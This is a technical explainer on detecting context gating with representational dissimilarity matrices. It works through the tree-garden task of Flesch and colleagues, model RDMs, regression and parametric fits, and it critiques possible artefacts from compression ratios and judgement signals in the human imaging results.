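# Detecting context gating with representational dissimilarity matrices: can compressed irrelevant features be an analysis artefact?

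## Context gating and representational dissimilarity matrices

Context gating is a proposed mechanism by which context reduces the influence of an irrelevant stimulus feature on activity in a brain or an artificial neural network. Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022), in *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, reported geometric signs of it in human cortex, monkey cortex and trained networks. Flesch, Mante and colleagues (2023), in *Are task representations gated in macaque prefrontal cortex?*, proposed that the monkey result more likely reflects response signals mixed into the analysis. This second paper was a joint note by members of the 2022 team and the team behind the original monkey experiment. If either gating or the way an analyst sorts the data can produce the same signature, any new finding of it needs a check on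 which one did.

### A task with two gardens

In a context-dependent task, a cue determines which of several stimulus features decides the correct answer. In the 2022 study, Flesch and colleagues showed participants pictures of trees that varied independently in leaf density and branch density, with five levels of each. A coloured frame around the picture indicated one of two gardens, and the participant chose whether to plant the tree there. In the first garden, only leaf density determined whether the tree would grow, so branch density was irrelevant. These roles were reversed in the second garden.

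Someone who has learned this task bases their choices on the branches in one garden but not in the other. Researchers cannot tell from choices alone at what stage of processing the branches stop having an influence, so they have to look at neural activity.

### Activity patterns as points in a space

*Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes the activity of a brain region as a point in a space with one axis for each neuron. The neuron's activity is the coordinate on that axis. In brain scans the axes are voxels (small blocks of tissue), and in artificial networks they are units. In a network with 100 hidden units, the response to one tree in one garden is a point in a 100-dimensional space. The arrangement of all the points is the geometry of the representation.

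In this space, a feature corresponds to a displacement. Going from sparse to dense leaves with the branches fixed moves the point by a vector **a**, and adding branches with the leaves fixed moves it by another vector **b**. The angle θ between them is given by cos θ = (**a**·**b**) / (|**a**||**b**|), so the two axes are orthogonal when **a**·**b** is zero. In that case, a downstream neuron that computes a weighted sum of the activity, with its weights pointing along **a**, gets the same total however many branches the tree has. Orthogonal axes can therefore keep two features from interfering with each other even when the same neurons carry both.

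Flesch and colleagues call a geometry "orthogonal" when the axis for leaves in the leaf garden is perpendicular to the axis for branches in the branch garden. But principal component analysis, a common way of reducing the activity of many neurons to a few dimensions, returns perpendicular axes whatever the data look like. Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026), in *The geometry of cognition*, therefore give weight to near-orthogonality only where the method does not impose it, and especially where it also appears in separate conditions or splits of the data.

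A feature counts as compressed when its levels lie closer together while it is irrelevant. Analyses compare the irrelevant feature either with the relevant feature in the same context or with itself in the context where it is relevant. These comparisons can give different results. Suppose a population responds twice as strongly to branches as to leaves in both gardens. The leaves will look compressed relative to the branches in the branch garden, even though context has no effect. Comparing leaves across the two gardens would show that their levels are equally far apart in both.

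### A dissimilarity matrix by hand

Take two units and four trees, all in the leaf garden. Unit 1 responds to leaves, with activity 0 for sparse and 4 for dense. Unit 2 responds to branches, with activity 0 for few and 4 for many. The four patterns are (0, 0) for a tree with sparse leaves and few branches, (0, 4) for sparse and many, (4, 0) for dense and few, and (4, 4) for dense and many. They form the corners of a square. The distance between two patterns is the ordinary Euclidean one, the square root of the summed squared differences, so the first and last trees are √(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 apart. Writing down every pair gives this table:

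| | sparse, few | sparse, many | dense, few | dense, many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **sparse, few** | 0 | 4 | 4 | 5.7 |
| **sparse, many** | 4 | 0 | 5.7 | 4 |
| **dense, few** | 4 | 5.7 | 0 | 4 |
| **dense, many** | 5.7 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

A representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) is a table of the distances between the activity patterns evoked by every pair of conditions. It is symmetric and has zeros on its diagonal, so four conditions yield six separate distances. The full tree task, with 25 kinds of tree in two gardens, has 50 conditions and yields 1,225.

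Now let the irrelevant feature shrink. If unit 2 rises only to 1 for a tree with many branches, the square becomes a narrow rectangle:

| | sparse, few | sparse, many | dense, few | dense, many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **sparse, few** | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4.1 |
| **sparse, many** | 1 | 0 | 4.1 | 4 |
| **dense, few** | 4 | 4.1 | 0 | 1 |
| **dense, many** | 4.1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Trees that differ only in their branches are now 1 apart instead of 4. Trees that differ only in their leaves are about as far apart as before, and trees that differ in both are closer together.

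Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares such matrices with one another. Usually one comes from measurements and the others are model RDMs, which an analyst computes from hypotheses about how the conditions are arranged. Suppose one hypothesis is that the population represents both features equally, which gives a matrix proportional to the first table. Another is that it represents leaves only, so the distance is 0 between trees with the same leaves and 1 otherwise. The six distances of the compressed matrix correlate above 0.99 with the leaves-only model and 0.53 with the equal-features model. The uncompressed matrix correlates 0.50 with the leaves-only model and 1 with the equal-features model. Even the wrong model reaches about 0.5 because both models separate trees with different leaves, so a positive correlation with one model means little until the analyst has tested competing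 models. Flesch and colleagues fitted seven model RDMs to their human brain data.

Because RDMs consist of distances, two RDMs over the same conditions can be compared directly, whatever the original axes were. Researchers don't have to match neurons to voxels, or either of them to the units of a network. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), which introduced the method, presents that matching as an obstacle to testing network models against brain data.

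The matrix does not record how each unit responded. Rotating the first square by 45 degrees and adding 3 to every value turns the patterns, in the same order as before, into (3, 3), (0.2, 5.8), (5.8, 5.8) and (3, 8.7). Each unit used to respond to one feature and now responds to both leaves and branches, but all six distances are unchanged. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019), in *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations*, note that going from recordings to an RDM discards the location of the neurons, the tuning of individual neurons, and any rotation or shift of the whole set of patterns. The distances still determine how well a linear decoder (a weighted sum of the activity) can recover any feature, if noise is equally large in every unit and for every stimulus.

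This loss matters for the study of gating because a population in which context silences one group of neurons can have the same RDM as a population in which every neuron changes a little. An RDM can therefore support the claim that population activity varies less with the irrelevant feature, but evidence about which cells are responsible has to come from the individual units.

### Gating and late selection

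A gate can easily produce the narrow rectangle. In the example, unit 2 receives an input of 0 or 4 from the branches. We assume it is a rectified linear unit, which outputs its total input when that is positive and zero otherwise. If the leaf garden adds an inhibitory input of −3, the unit outputs 0 for few branches and 1 for many, which gives the second table. If the inhibition is −4 or stronger, it outputs 0 in both cases. In the branch garden, the inhibition would apply to unit 1 instead. The networks trained by Flesch and colleagues learned something close to this, with context inputs that switch different sets of hidden units on and off.

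A gate may act at the stage being measured or at any earlier stage. *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating* (Barbosa, Proville and colleagues, 2023) places one in the primary auditory cortex of rats, under the control of prefrontal cortex. The rats judged either the pitch or the location of a sound. Auditory cortex carried both features in both contexts along a shared sensory axis, but the relevant sound also moved activity along an additional axis. Prefrontal cortex carried only the decision. In auditory cortex, a feature is therefore compressed when irrelevant, compared with when it is relevant, because relevance adds a dimension. This fits poorly with a simple picture of suppression, since the shared axis carries the feature in either context.

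The rival account is late selection, in which the irrelevant feature stays represented but does not affect the decision. Mante, Sussillo and colleagues argued for it in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (2013), using recordings from monkeys that judged either the motion or the colour of a field of dots. Irrelevant motion still reached prefrontal cortex, and its signal was only somewhat weaker than that of relevant motion. In one of the two monkeys, strong motion in the colour context moved population activity further along the motion axis than moderate motion did in the motion context. Yet the strong irrelevant motion had almost no effect on the animal's choices, while the moderate relevant motion had a large one. The strength of the representation could therefore hardly have determined whether the monkey used it.

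In *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024) describe how a circuit can carry a signal without acting on it. They assume that the decision builds up along a line in the activity space, and that activity pushed off the line drifts back onto it. A brief pulse of evidence displaces the activity by **i**. The selection vector, **s**, summarises how the circuit's own dynamics turn a displacement into lasting movement along the line. In a linear approximation, the net effect of the pulse on the decision is the product **s**·**i**, and the task requires only that this be larger when the feature is relevant than when it is not. Complete gating does this by setting **i** to zero in the irrelevant context. The late selection that Mante and colleagues found in a trained recurrent network leaves **i** unchanged and changes **s**,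 so that the irrelevant pulse pushes the activity off the line and the activity then returns to roughly where it started.

The two accounts make different predictions for an RDM. If a gate acts at or before the recorded stage, conditions that differ only in the irrelevant feature should lie close together at that stage. If selection is late, they should stay nearly as far apart as they are when that feature is relevant. The second prediction holds only for an area that receives the sensory inputs. A downstream area that carries only the finished choice will not represent the irrelevant feature under either account, so its absence is informative only alongside an argument about where in the processing chain the recording was made. The dispute is still open: Pagan and colleagues cite several studies on each side, find their own rat recordings incompatible with early gating, and acknowledge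 that the answer may differ between tasks and individuals.

Artificial networks can also either keep or compress irrelevant features. In *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents*, Flesch, Saxe and Summerfield (2023) link the outcome to two training regimes. Large initial weights favour lazy learning, in which the hidden layer stays near its random starting point and training mostly adjusts the readout, the weights from the hidden layer to the output. Small initial weights favour rich learning, in which training reshapes the hidden layer to fit the task. Random projections roughly preserve distances, so the RDM of a lazy network tends to resemble that of its inputs, with both features intact in both contexts. Rich learning can remove the feature that is irrelevant in each context.

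### Compression in the activity and compression from the analysis

Whether an RDM supports a claim about mechanism depends on why some of its distances are small. To fill in an RDM, an analyst sorts trials by their labels, averages the activity within each group and measures how far apart the averages are. Any systematic difference in activity between two groups affects that distance, even if it is unrelated to the labelled feature. The animal's upcoming movement can produce such a difference, and the 2023 note attributes the pattern of distances in the monkey data to this movement signal.

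Suppose a feature separates two patterns by 4 in both contexts. Suppose also that, only while the feature is relevant, some other signal differs between the same two groups of trials and separates them by a further 6 in a perpendicular direction. The measured distance is then √(4² + 6²) ≈ 7.2 when the feature is relevant and 4 when it is not. The extra signal has inflated the relevant distance, so an analyst who takes the ratio will wrongly report that the feature shrinks to a little over half its size when it is irrelevant. Correlating RDMs does not reveal the error, because correlation ignores overall scale: a matrix in which the irrelevant distances have halved and one in which the relevant distances have doubled can fit the same model equally well. Late selection would also leave the irrelevant feature intact, so a contaminated matrix can favour gating in a circuit that has none.

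Compression that is really in the activity is much better evidence, though it does not quite settle how the circuit selects. Pagan and colleagues construct a case in which a feature has more influence on the decision in the context where its representation is weaker. With **s** = (1, 0) in both contexts, a relevant pulse of (2, 0) moves the decision by 2, while an irrelevant pulse of (0, 4), twice as large, does not move it. A circuit could also shrink an irrelevant input that its dynamics would have kept from affecting the decision anyway.

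## How model matrices for gating are built and fitted

Flesch and colleagues turned each hypothesis into a model RDM by giving every condition a position in a small imaginary space and measuring the distances between the positions.

### From conditions to coordinates

Each of the 50 conditions in the tree task gets three coordinates, (c, b, l). The context c is 0 for the leaf garden and 1 for the branch garden, and the branch level b and leaf level l each run from −2 to 2. For example, a tree in the leaf garden with the fewest branches and the most leaves has coordinates (0, −2, 2).

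The grid model uses these coordinates unchanged. Each garden is a flat 5-by-5 grid, and the two grids are parallel, 1 unit apart. The trees at (0, −2, 2) and (0, 1, −2) differ by 3 in branches and 4 in leaves, so the distance between them is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The model RDM contains this distance for every pair of trees.

To get the orthogonal model, the analyst multiplies each garden's rows by a projection matrix that sets the irrelevant coordinate to zero. For the leaf garden, the matrix has 1, 0 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the row (0, b, l) becomes (0, 0, l), which keeps the context and the leaves. For the branch garden, the diagonal is 1, 1 and 0, so (1, b, l) becomes (1, b, 0). This collapses each grid into a line, and the two lines are perpendicular.

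The parallel model starts from those two lines and turns one of them by 90 degrees, so that both run in the same direction. The full set of hypotheses is:

| Model | Leaf garden | Branch garden |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | (0, b, l) | (1, b, l) |
| Rotated grid | (0, l, −b) | (1, b, l) |
| Orthogonal | (0, 0, l) | (1, b, 0) |
| Parallel | (0, l, 0) | (1, b, 0) |
| Branches only | (0, b, 0) | (1, b, 0) |
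| Leaves only | (0, 0, l) | (1, 0, l) |
| Diagonal | (0, (b + l)/√2) | (1, (b + l)/√2) |

The rotated grid keeps both features but aligns the relevant feature of one garden with that of the other. The two single-feature models cover the possibility that a visual area responds to shape or colour regardless of the task. The diagonal model describes someone who ignores the garden and judges every tree by one rule that combines leaves and branches, which gives the right choice about 70% of the time.

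The shared axis of the parallel model represents how well a tree will grow, so it depends on what the participant learned. Flesch and colleagues varied between participants whether more or fewer leaves were better, and did the same for branches. For a participant who learned that sparse leaves and dense branches were good, the leaf coordinate changes sign and the leaf garden becomes (0, −l, 0). The grid and orthogonal RDMs are the same for all participants.

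Anyone rebuilding the matrices from the published formulas should check this sign. The paper's text says its first projection matrix keeps branches, but the printed matrix keeps leaves. Combined with the printed rotation, it sends high leaf levels to the low end of the branch axis even when more is better in both gardens, which would make the lines antiparallel. Swapping the two projection matrices gives the correct rotation. Flesch's (2022) doctoral thesis on the same experiments, *Representation Learning for Continual Task Performance*, prints the same matrices and describes the parallel model as encoding only the signed distance to the category boundary.

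A plot of two parallel lines is not enough to establish the parallel model, because the branches-only model also consists of two parallel lines. The models differ in where each tree sits along the lines. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* (Flesch, Nagy and colleagues, 2022) uses the word "parallel" for a network that learned one task, then a second, and afterwards treated the first task as if it were the second. Such a network orders its inputs by the same feature in both contexts, so it corresponds to a single-feature model in the table above and fails the first task. A network with the geometry of the parallel model could solve both tasks.

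### Eight conditions, twenty-eight pairs

A smaller version of the task shows how much these hypotheses overlap. Each feature has two levels, −1 and 1, and the gardens are 1 apart. This gives 8 conditions and 28 pairs, which fall into six groups. The table lists squared distances because they are whole numbers and have a property used below.

| Pair of conditions | Number of pairs | Grid | Orthogonal |
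|---|---|---|---|
| Same garden, only the relevant feature differs | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Same garden, only the irrelevant feature differs | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Same garden, both features differ | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Different gardens, same tree | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Different gardens, one feature differs | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Different gardens, both features differ | 4 | 9 | 3 |

Under the orthogonal model, a tree in the leaf garden is at (0, 0, ±1) and a tree in the branch garden is at (1, ±1, 0), so the squared distance between them is always 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Under the grid model, the squared distances for the same pairs range from 1 to 9.

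Across all 28 pairs, the two columns correlate at 0.24. With the full five levels, the correlation rises to 0.55, partly because the distances between gardens now vary in the orthogonal model too. In that model, a tree with an extreme level of its relevant feature is far from every tree in the other garden, and such trees also tend to be far away under the grid model. A brain region with a perfect grid would therefore correlate at 0.55 with the orthogonal model, even with no gating.

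The orthogonal and parallel models overlap even more, with a correlation of 0.64 in the small version. Within a garden they are identical, since both keep the relevant feature and drop the irrelevant one. They differ only between gardens, where the parallel model sets the squared distance between two trees to 1 if they call for the same response and 5 if they do not. Only comparisons between gardens can therefore favour one model over the other. Evidence that the irrelevant feature has shrunk comes from within each garden, so it does not help to choose between them.

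### Adding two geometries

The squared distance between patterns i and j is G(i,i) + G(j,j) − 2G(i,j), where G is the table of inner products between all pairs of patterns. If a region contains two groups of neurons, joining their patterns into one longer pattern adds the two groups' inner products, and therefore their squared distances. The same holds for any two codes that occupy perpendicular subspaces, even if every neuron takes part in both.

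A region's RDM can therefore be an exact sum of two model RDMs. If one group of neurons has the grid geometry and another has the orthogonal geometry, two trees in the same garden that differ only in the relevant feature have a squared distance of 4 + 4 = 8. Two that differ only in the irrelevant feature have a squared distance of 4 + 0 = 4. Each model correctly describes part of this region, so choosing between them would leave out the other part. The software package rsatoolbox supports this kind of analysis, and its *Flexible models* explains how to treat an RDM as a weighted sum of several model RDMs and find the best-fitting weights.

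Unsquared distances do not add. For two trees in the same garden that differ in both features, the grid distance is √8 ≈ 2.83 and the orthogonal distance is 2, but the distance in the combined code is √12 ≈ 3.46, which is less than their sum of 4.83. Flesch and colleagues built their model RDMs from unsquared Euclidean distances, so a weighted sum of those matrices can only approximate the RDM of a mixed region. In this example, a weighted sum of the two unsquared matrices still accounts for more than 99% of the variance in the distances of the combined code, but the weights no longer measure exactly how much each group contributes.

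Even exact weights do not identify the mechanism. Positive weights for both the grid and orthogonal models could come from partial gating throughout a region, or from a mix of neurons that gate completely and neurons that do not gate. For example, if a single population shrinks the irrelevant feature to half its length, the feature's squared distances fall to a quarter. Within each garden, this produces the same squared distances as a mixture of one quarter grid and three quarters orthogonal. The two cases differ only in the distances between gardens. The squared distance between a tree's representations in the two gardens is 1.5 in the half-compressed population and 2.5 in the mixture.

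### Regression on the matrices

Because the models overlap, Flesch and colleagues fitted them together. For the brain data, they estimated an activity pattern for each of the 50 conditions in each of six scanning runs, which gave a 300-by-300 distance matrix. They discarded distances between patterns from the same run, because shared noise could distort them, and repeated each 50-by-50 model matrix to match the brain matrix. This left 37,500 distances for each participant and region.

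They then z-scored each matrix, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and ran a multiple regression:

measured RDM = β₀ + β₁·grid + β₂·rotated grid + β₃·orthogonal + β₄·parallel + β₅·branches + β₆·leaves + β₇·diagonal

Each coefficient estimates how many standard deviations the measured distances rise when one model's distances rise by one standard deviation and the other six stay fixed. A t-test across participants checks whether the average coefficient differs from zero.

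Because the other models stay fixed, a coefficient depends on which of them the analyst included. With two z-scored predictors, the first coefficient is

β₁ = (r₁ − r₁₂·r₂) / (1 − r₁₂²),

where r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of the two models with the data and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. Suppose the data are a perfect grid in the eight-condition task, and use squared distances throughout. If the orthogonal model is the only predictor, its coefficient is 0.24. If the analyst adds the grid model, r₂ becomes 1, the numerator becomes 0.24 − 0.24 × 1, and the orthogonal coefficient drops to zero. The data have not changed.

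For the artificial networks, Flesch and colleagues used only three predictors: grid, orthogonal and parallel. The brain analysis used more, so the two sets of coefficients are not comparable in size. The shorter list also makes it easier for a wrong model to fit best. For example, if a network responds only to branches in both contexts, fitting its squared distances in the eight-condition task with these three models gives coefficients of 0.62 for the grid model, 0.02 for the orthogonal model and 0 for the parallel model. The grid model is easily the best of the three, although the network carries no information about leaves. If a branches-only model were included, it would get a coefficient of 1 and the others 0. The networks in the study solved both tasks, which rules out this example, but the omission would matter for a network whose performance is uneven.

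All seven models place the gardens exactly 1 apart, and none of them represents the difference between gardens alone. For squared distances, however, the other predictors can be combined to produce the missing one, because adding branches-only to leaves-only and subtracting grid gives the context difference. The regression will use this combination whenever the actual distance between the gardens differs from 1.

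Wide separation between the gardens can make the grid coefficient negative even when a region represents both features in full in both gardens. If the squared distance between the gardens in such a region is 3 instead of 1, the exact solution before z-scoring is 2 for branches-only, 2 for leaves-only and −1 for the grid. Z-scoring does not change the sign of the grid coefficient. In a purely orthogonal region with the same separation, the grid coefficient would also be negative, while the orthogonal coefficient would stay at 1. A low or negative grid coefficient is therefore weak evidence that the irrelevant feature is missing, and a positive orthogonal coefficient is better evidence that the relevant feature dominates. With unsquared models, these solutions are no longer exact, but the grid coefficient still depends on how strongly a region separates the contexts.

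### A model with adjustable geometry

Comparing a region with a fixed list of hypotheses can only show which extreme it resembles. Flesch and colleagues therefore also fitted a parametric model in which the geometry varies continuously. Of its six parameters, one sets the separation between the gardens, s, and another sets the angle θ by which one garden's grid is rotated relative to the other's. The other four set the compression, κ, of each feature in each garden. The model multiplies a feature's coordinate by 1 − κ, so κ = 0 leaves the feature intact and κ = 1 removes it.

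With no compression and no rotation, this is the grid model. Setting κ to 1 for both irrelevant features gives the orthogonal model, and then rotating one garden by 90 degrees gives the parallel model. The rotated grid and the two single-feature models are also special cases, but the diagonal model is not, because the parameters scale the leaf and branch axes separately and cannot collapse them onto a line between the two.

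An optimisation routine adjusts the six parameters to minimise the squared difference between model and measured RDMs. The result depends on where the search begins, so Flesch and colleagues ran it from 1,000 random starting points and averaged the estimates. Averaging is safe when all the searches end near the same estimates, but if two very different sets of estimates fit equally well, their average may fit badly.

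The separation parameter, s, illustrates the problem because placing the branch garden at s or −s gives the same distances. Searches that ended on both sides would average out near zero. The reported averages are clearly positive, which implies that the fit or its starting points kept s positive. The average would then be positive for any region, so testing it against zero is uninformative. The reported z-value for this parameter is 4.86 in all four brain regions, the value a signed-rank test gives when all 31 participants have positive estimates.

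More than one kind of code can give a mean rotation near zero, which Flesch and colleagues took to show that features keep the axes they have in the input. If each garden drove its own set of neurons, so that leaves in one garden shared no axis with leaves in the other, any angle θ and its opposite −θ would fit equally well, and fits from random starts spread evenly around zero would also average near zero. Averaging across participants can also hide a code aligned with the response. Such a code needs a 90-degree rotation in one direction for people who learned the same reward direction for both features, and in the other direction for people who learned opposite ones. Unless the fit recodes the feature levels by reward, these angles cancel in the group average. The parallel model in the regression takes each participant's rewards into account, so it is the better test for a shared response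 axis.

The published summary of compression is a log ratio:

compression index = log(κ of the relevant feature / κ of the irrelevant feature)

As printed, the index is negative when the irrelevant feature shrinks more. With κ = 0.1 for the relevant feature and 0.8 for the irrelevant one, it is log(0.1/0.8) ≈ −2.1. Yet the reported statistics are positive where the text describes stronger compression of irrelevant features. The formula is also undefined for a perfect grid, where both κ values are zero. A ratio of what remains of each feature, (1 − κ) for relevant over (1 − κ) for irrelevant, avoids both problems. Its log is log(0.9/0.2) ≈ 1.5 here and 0 for a grid. Flesch's thesis also prints the original formula, so the discrepancy is not a typesetting error in the journal.

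The methods section limits rotation to 90 degrees either way but gives no limits for the compression parameter κ. According to a figure caption, features can expand or contract, but expansion requires a negative κ, which can make the printed log ratio undefined. I think the positive results make most sense if the analysis used the lengths that remain after compression, but this is my interpretation.

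### Suppression or amplification

Whichever way round it is written, a ratio has a limitation that no correction of the formula can remove. Suppose that before the task begins, a population represents leaves and branches equally, with 4 units between their low and high levels. Context could then change the geometry in two ways:

| Case | Relevant feature | Irrelevant feature | Log ratio of lengths |
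|---|---|---|---|
| Before the task | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Irrelevant feature suppressed | 4 | 2 | 0.69 |
| Relevant feature amplified | 8 | 4 | 0.69 |

Only the first of these changes is gating, but the ratio is the same for both. The regression can't distinguish them either if amplification also doubles the distance between gardens, because z-scoring, like correlation, removes differences in overall scale.

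In their supplement, Flesch and colleagues use a second ratio, the "aspect ratio", for a recurrent network model. It divides activity encoding the irrelevant feature by activity encoding the relevant one, so it falls as compression increases. Like the first ratio, it compares two features within one context and would fall if activity encoding the relevant feature grew.

Flesch and colleagues computed the index separately for each garden, which rules out a fixed preference for one feature. A constant two-to-one preference for branches gives a log ratio of relevant to irrelevant length of 0.69 in the branch garden and −0.69 in the leaf garden. If the log ratio is positive in both gardens, at least one feature must be longer when it is relevant than when it is not, so context has somehow changed the measured distances.

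The four compression parameters also let a researcher compare each feature with itself across the two gardens, but this comparison cannot separate suppression from amplification either. If leaves measure 8 when relevant and 4 when irrelevant, they may have doubled in the leaf garden or halved in the branch garden. Telling these apart requires a third measurement on the same scale, from a condition in which neither feature matters. In the table's example, leaves would measure 4 in that condition if they were amplified in the leaf garden, and 8 if they were suppressed in the branch garden.

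## Evidence from human brain imaging

The tree experiment provides the most direct human evidence for compressed irrelevant features on perpendicular axes. Its design removes the participant's movement as a possible source of spurious compression, but not the judgement about whether to plant the tree.

### The experiment and its fits by region

Flesch and colleagues recruited 32 people in Granada and analysed brain scans from 31, excluding one because of an equipment failure. Participants had to learn which feature mattered in each garden from rewards and penalties, in 900 online trials that covered first one garden and then the other. The next day they judged 600 trees in the scanner, with the gardens in random order and no feedback. Their accuracy was 88%, up from 64% before the main training.

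The options "plant" and "don't plant" appeared on either side of the tree, and their sides varied randomly from trial to trial, so the same judgement could require the left button on one trial and the right button on another. The 600 trials were spread over 50 conditions and six runs, so each activity pattern comes from only about two trials, which is too few for left and right presses to balance out within a run. But a chance imbalance in one run does not recur in the next. Because the analysis used only distances between patterns from different runs, these imbalances add noise without consistently favouring any model.

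To find regions of interest, Flesch and colleagues used a searchlight, which repeats the regression on model RDMs in a small sphere around every point in the brain. They defined each participant's regions from the peaks in the other participants' data, so that the same noise could not affect both the choice of a region and the test of its fit. The table gives the t-values for five of the seven models. A value above about 2.6 passes the study's threshold, which corrects for testing seven models.

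| Region | Grid | Orthogonal | Parallel | Branches only | Leaves only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early visual cortex | 3.46 | 1.76 | −0.75 | 4.74 | −3.43 |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | 0.60 | 8.18 | −1.31 | 0.19 | −1.59 |
| Posterior parietal cortex | 1.31 | 7.77 | −1.41 | −0.35 | −2.19 |
| Mid-cingulate cortex | 1.08 | 7.17 | −1.88 | −0.50 | −1.26 |

In the prefrontal, parietal and mid-cingulate regions, only the orthogonal model has a significant positive coefficient, and the effect is large and consistent across participants. But the orthogonal model had already fit well in these regions in the searchlight analysis of other people, so the result does not show how common this geometry is across frontoparietal cortex.

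In early visual cortex, the branches-only model fits best and the grid model also passes the threshold. The positive grid coefficient is weak evidence that this region represents leaves, although Flesch and colleagues conclude that it represents both features in both gardens. A region that ignores leaves can produce the same pattern of signs. Suppose a region responds only to branches, and the squared distance between the gardens is 0.5 instead of the 1 that the models assume. For squared distances, the exact solution is then 0.5 for the grid model, 0.5 for branches-only and −0.5 for leaves-only. The negative leaves-only coefficient cancels the leaf distances in the grid model.

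### Decoding across gardens

Flesch and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to read the relevant feature from brain activity, for example to tell trees with dense leaves from trees with sparse leaves in the leaf garden. On held-out runs, the classifiers performed above chance in all four regions, with t-values from 4.13 to 8.99. When tested on the same feature in the other garden, where it was irrelevant, they still performed above chance in early visual cortex (t = 8.44). Their performance did not pass the corrected threshold in dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (t = 2.32), posterior parietal cortex (t = 1.85) or mid-cingulate cortex (t = 1.22).

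The prefrontal result would have passed an uncorrected threshold (p = 0.0275), so a weak trace of the irrelevant feature may well remain there. Establishing a difference between the gardens would also require comparing the two accuracies directly, because a result can be significant in one garden and not the other without the two differing significantly.

A classifier can also fail to transfer for reasons other than compression. If the brain represents leafiness at full strength in the branch garden but along a new axis, a classifier trained in the leaf garden will miss it. A classifier trained on the irrelevant feature would detect it, but this study trained classifiers only on relevant features. The RDM analysis does not have this problem, because the distance between two trees in the same garden does not depend on the direction of the axis. Flesch and colleagues also averaged accuracy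 over the two gardens, so strong decoding of branches could hide weak decoding of leaves, and the averages cannot settle what early visual cortex represents.

### Compression where the models found no task-specific code

The parametric model gave a positive compression index in all three frontoparietal regions, which Flesch and colleagues interpret as compression of the irrelevant feature relative to the relevant one. But the index was also positive in early visual cortex, with z = 2.25 in the leaf garden and 4.10 in the branch garden. This fits poorly with their conclusion that context had little effect on early visual representations. A fixed preference for branches cannot explain the result, because such a preference would make the index negative in the leaf garden.

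One possibility is that attention changes early visual cortex slightly, and the index detects this while the fixed models do not. The orthogonal model reached conventional significance there (one-sided p = 0.044) but missed the corrected threshold. In the supplement, Flesch and colleagues compare three regression models, which contain the branches-only model, the orthogonal model, or both. In early visual cortex, the branches-only model best described an estimated 50% of participants, the orthogonal model 12%, and the combined model 38%. A sizeable minority may therefore have had some task-specific coding there. In dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the orthogonal model alone best described an estimated 82% of participants.

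The index may also respond to a signal other than the features. The supplement reports that activity in early visual cortex varied with a tree's distance from the category boundary on the relevant feature, but not on the irrelevant one. Trees far from the boundary are easier to judge. Suppose a region represents both features equally and also represents this ease on a separate axis at the same scale. Levels −2 and 0 are then √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8 apart on the relevant feature, but 2 apart on the irrelevant one. Levels −2 and 2 are equally easy, so they are 4 apart on both. A fit that pools all pairs can then find slight compression of the irrelevant feature relative to the relevant one. Comparing only the opposite extremes of each feature would remove this effect.

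Under either explanation, a positive index does not show that the code is orthogonal. A modest change in a region that mostly represents its input can also produce a positive index, so the size of the index matters more than whether it differs from zero. The reported tests compare each region's index with zero, but testing whether compression is stronger in prefrontal than in early visual cortex would bear more directly on the claim.

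The z-values show how consistent the index was across participants. A signed-rank test ranks participants by the absolute size of their estimates and adds up the ranks of those with positive estimates. With 31 participants, the sum can reach 496. By chance it would average 248, with a standard deviation of about 51, so z cannot exceed 248/51 ≈ 4.86. In the frontoparietal regions, z was between 4.53 and 4.86, so nearly every participant had a positive index. This is informative because the index could have been negative, as it evidently was for some participants in early visual cortex.

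The context offset reached this maximum in every region, but its sign is arbitrary, so the consistency across regions may come from the fitting procedure. The published methods describe the optimisation as constrained but give no bounds for the offset. The plot in Flesch's thesis runs from 0 to 2, which is consistent with a lower bound of zero but does not establish one. A more useful test would compare the fitted offset with offsets fitted after shuffling the garden labels. Some separation between the two gardens would be unsurprising anyway, at least in visual cortex, because their frames had different colours.

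### The judgement that remains

Random button assignment separates the movement from the judgement, but it cannot separate the judgement from the relevant feature, because that feature determines the correct judgement. Someone who has learned that dense leaves are good will plant trees with dense leaves in the leaf garden and reject those with sparse leaves, whatever their branches look like.

A region that carries only this judgement will separate trees by leaves in the leaf garden and by branches in the branch garden. The irrelevant feature will look fully compressed, compared both with the relevant feature and with itself when it is relevant. But the selection may have happened anywhere upstream.

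Such a region fits the parallel model if "plant" has the same direction in both gardens. If the two gardens have perpendicular judgement axes, its representation closely resembles the orthogonal model. The match is exact in the smaller version of the task, with two levels per feature, because the judgement is then +1 or −1 along one axis in the leaf garden and along the other in the branch garden, and these are the coordinates of the orthogonal model.

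With five levels, the two hypotheses differ slightly. A feature code spaces the levels evenly, while a judgement code jumps at the boundary. If participants plant the middle trees half the time, the within-garden distances under the two codes still correlate at 0.87. None of the seven models contains such a jump, so the regression would assign much of a context-specific judgement signal to the orthogonal model.

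Adding a model with a jump would help distinguish a judgement code from a feature code. Under a pure judgement code, the two highest levels of the relevant feature should coincide, while under a feature code they should be as far apart as any other neighbouring levels. But the brain may also represent the expected reward for planting, which rose in five steps with the relevant feature. A reward code with perpendicular axes for the two gardens has the same geometry as the orthogonal model. To separate reward from the feature, an experimenter would have to reverse the rule for the same person, so that dense leaves are good in some blocks and bad in others. The tree experiment varied the rule's direction only between participants.

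The parallel model's coefficients were slightly negative in every region. If the gardens shared a judgement axis, trees in different gardens should be closer together when they call for the same judgement, which would make these coefficients positive. The result counts against a strong shared signal, although noisy data could hide a weak one. It is not evidence against a context-specific signal, because when the judgement axes are perpendicular, "plant" in one garden is equally far from "plant" and "don't plant" in the other, and the expected parallel coefficient is about zero. Flesch and colleagues suggest that participants had little reason to use a shared response code because the buttons kept changing. That may be right for movements, but it does not rule out a code for the judgement, which participants needed on every trial before they could choose a button.

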